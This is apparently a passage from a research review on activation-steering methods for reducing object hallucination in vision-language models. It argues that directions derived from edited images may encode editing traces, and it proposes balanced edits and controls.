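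Dastmalchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish a model's activations for edited images from its activations for the originals. Accuracy was 86% to 89% at every layer, compared with 73% to 80% when they altered the caption instead of the image. They take this as a sign that edited images reveal more meaningful hallucination directions. But traces of redrawing in the edited images would also make the two groups easy to separate.

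Another mismatch is that the edited image contains grapes that the caption leaves out, whereas in a hallucination the caption mentions grapes that the image lacks. CIPHER may work because its directions represent plausible extra objects, and removing those directions makes the model less likely to mention such objects, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The results on unedited photographs count in CIPHER's favour. If the subspace represented only the effects of redrawing, removing it from the activations for ordinary photographs should have done little. The study does not report two controls that would settle more of the question. One is to remove a random subspace of the same size. The other is to redraw each photograph with its *true* caption and compare that version with the one that has grapes, so that both images have gone through Stable Diffusion.

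The same confusion can affect other methods. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues derived a direction by comparing recoloured images with the originals, but tested it only on other recoloured images, so its effect on ordinary images is unknown. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a clean photograph, paired with a list of its objects, with a noised copy, paired with a list of absent objects, so the resulting direction mixes the effects of the noise and the false list.

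### Balancing the edits

The problem is easiest to see for removals. Let $a$ be the change in activations that comes from the keyboard's absence, and $e_r$ the change that comes from traces of the removal. If the two simply add up, a set of removal pairs gives

$$d_{\text{removal}}=a+e_r.$$

Now take photographs of desks that never had a keyboard and insert one. This time the edited image is the one *with* the keyboard, so the traces of insertion, $e_i$, have the opposite sign:

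$$d_{\text{insertion}}=a-e_i.$$

Averaging the removal direction with the reversed insertion direction gives $a+(e_r-e_i)/2$, where $a$ is the shift in activations caused by the object's absence, and $e_r$ and $e_i$ are the shifts caused by removal and insertion traces. Suppose $a$ has length 2 and $e_r$ has length 3, at right angles to $a$. The removal direction alone then has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with $a$, where 1 would be a perfect match. If $e_i$ points the same way as $e_r$ and has length 2, averaging raises the similarity to 0.97.

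Removing an object can leave different traces in an image than inserting one, so editing both images in a pair the same way is safer. Researchers could start with an image of an empty desk, then insert a keyboard in one version and a book of the same size in the other. They would need to vary the second object across pairs, because otherwise the direction separating the two versions in the model's internal activity would represent "book" as much as "no keyboard".

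Some existing studies use part of this design. In Visual CounterFact's size pairs, both images are composites, made by resizing the same two cut-out objects and placing them on a line. The colour pairs lack this balance, but Golovanevsky and colleagues avoided the problem in their own steering experiments by using one edited image with two different questions, so the traces were the same in both runs. Lietzow and colleagues did the same in their patching experiments. In Golovanevsky and colleagues' experiments, adding the resulting direction switched 92.5% of the targeted colour answers from the usual colour to the visible one. Because the image is the same in both runs, this method can't show how a model represents a change in the image.

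*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closer to object hallucination because it tests steering with yes-or-no questions about whether a particular coloured shape is present. Its 1,296 generated images come in pairs that swap one shape for another among 4 to 40 distractors. The same procedure generates both images in a pair, so neither is edited. However, geometric shapes have no usual setting, such as a desk.

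Jiang and colleagues use no altered images. They take the direction from the model's activations for the object's name, then remove it from the image activations. When human annotations identified the hallucinated objects, this lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination from 51.1% to 35.5%. Removing objects one at a time eliminated 86.0% of the hallucinated ones from its captions but only 6.9% of the real ones. Because the direction comes from a word, it can't contain traces of image editing, but the objects to remove must be identified first.

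None of these studies balances the edits and then tests an object-presence direction on unedited photographs. Researchers could check whether the direction separates unedited photographs of desks with keyboards from those of desks without them, and whether adding it to the model's activations changes the model's answers. They should also test the direction on photographs and their no-op versions. If it separates those, it still partly encodes whether an image was edited. Photographed pairs like ObjectDrop's would be ideal for the test on unedited photographs.
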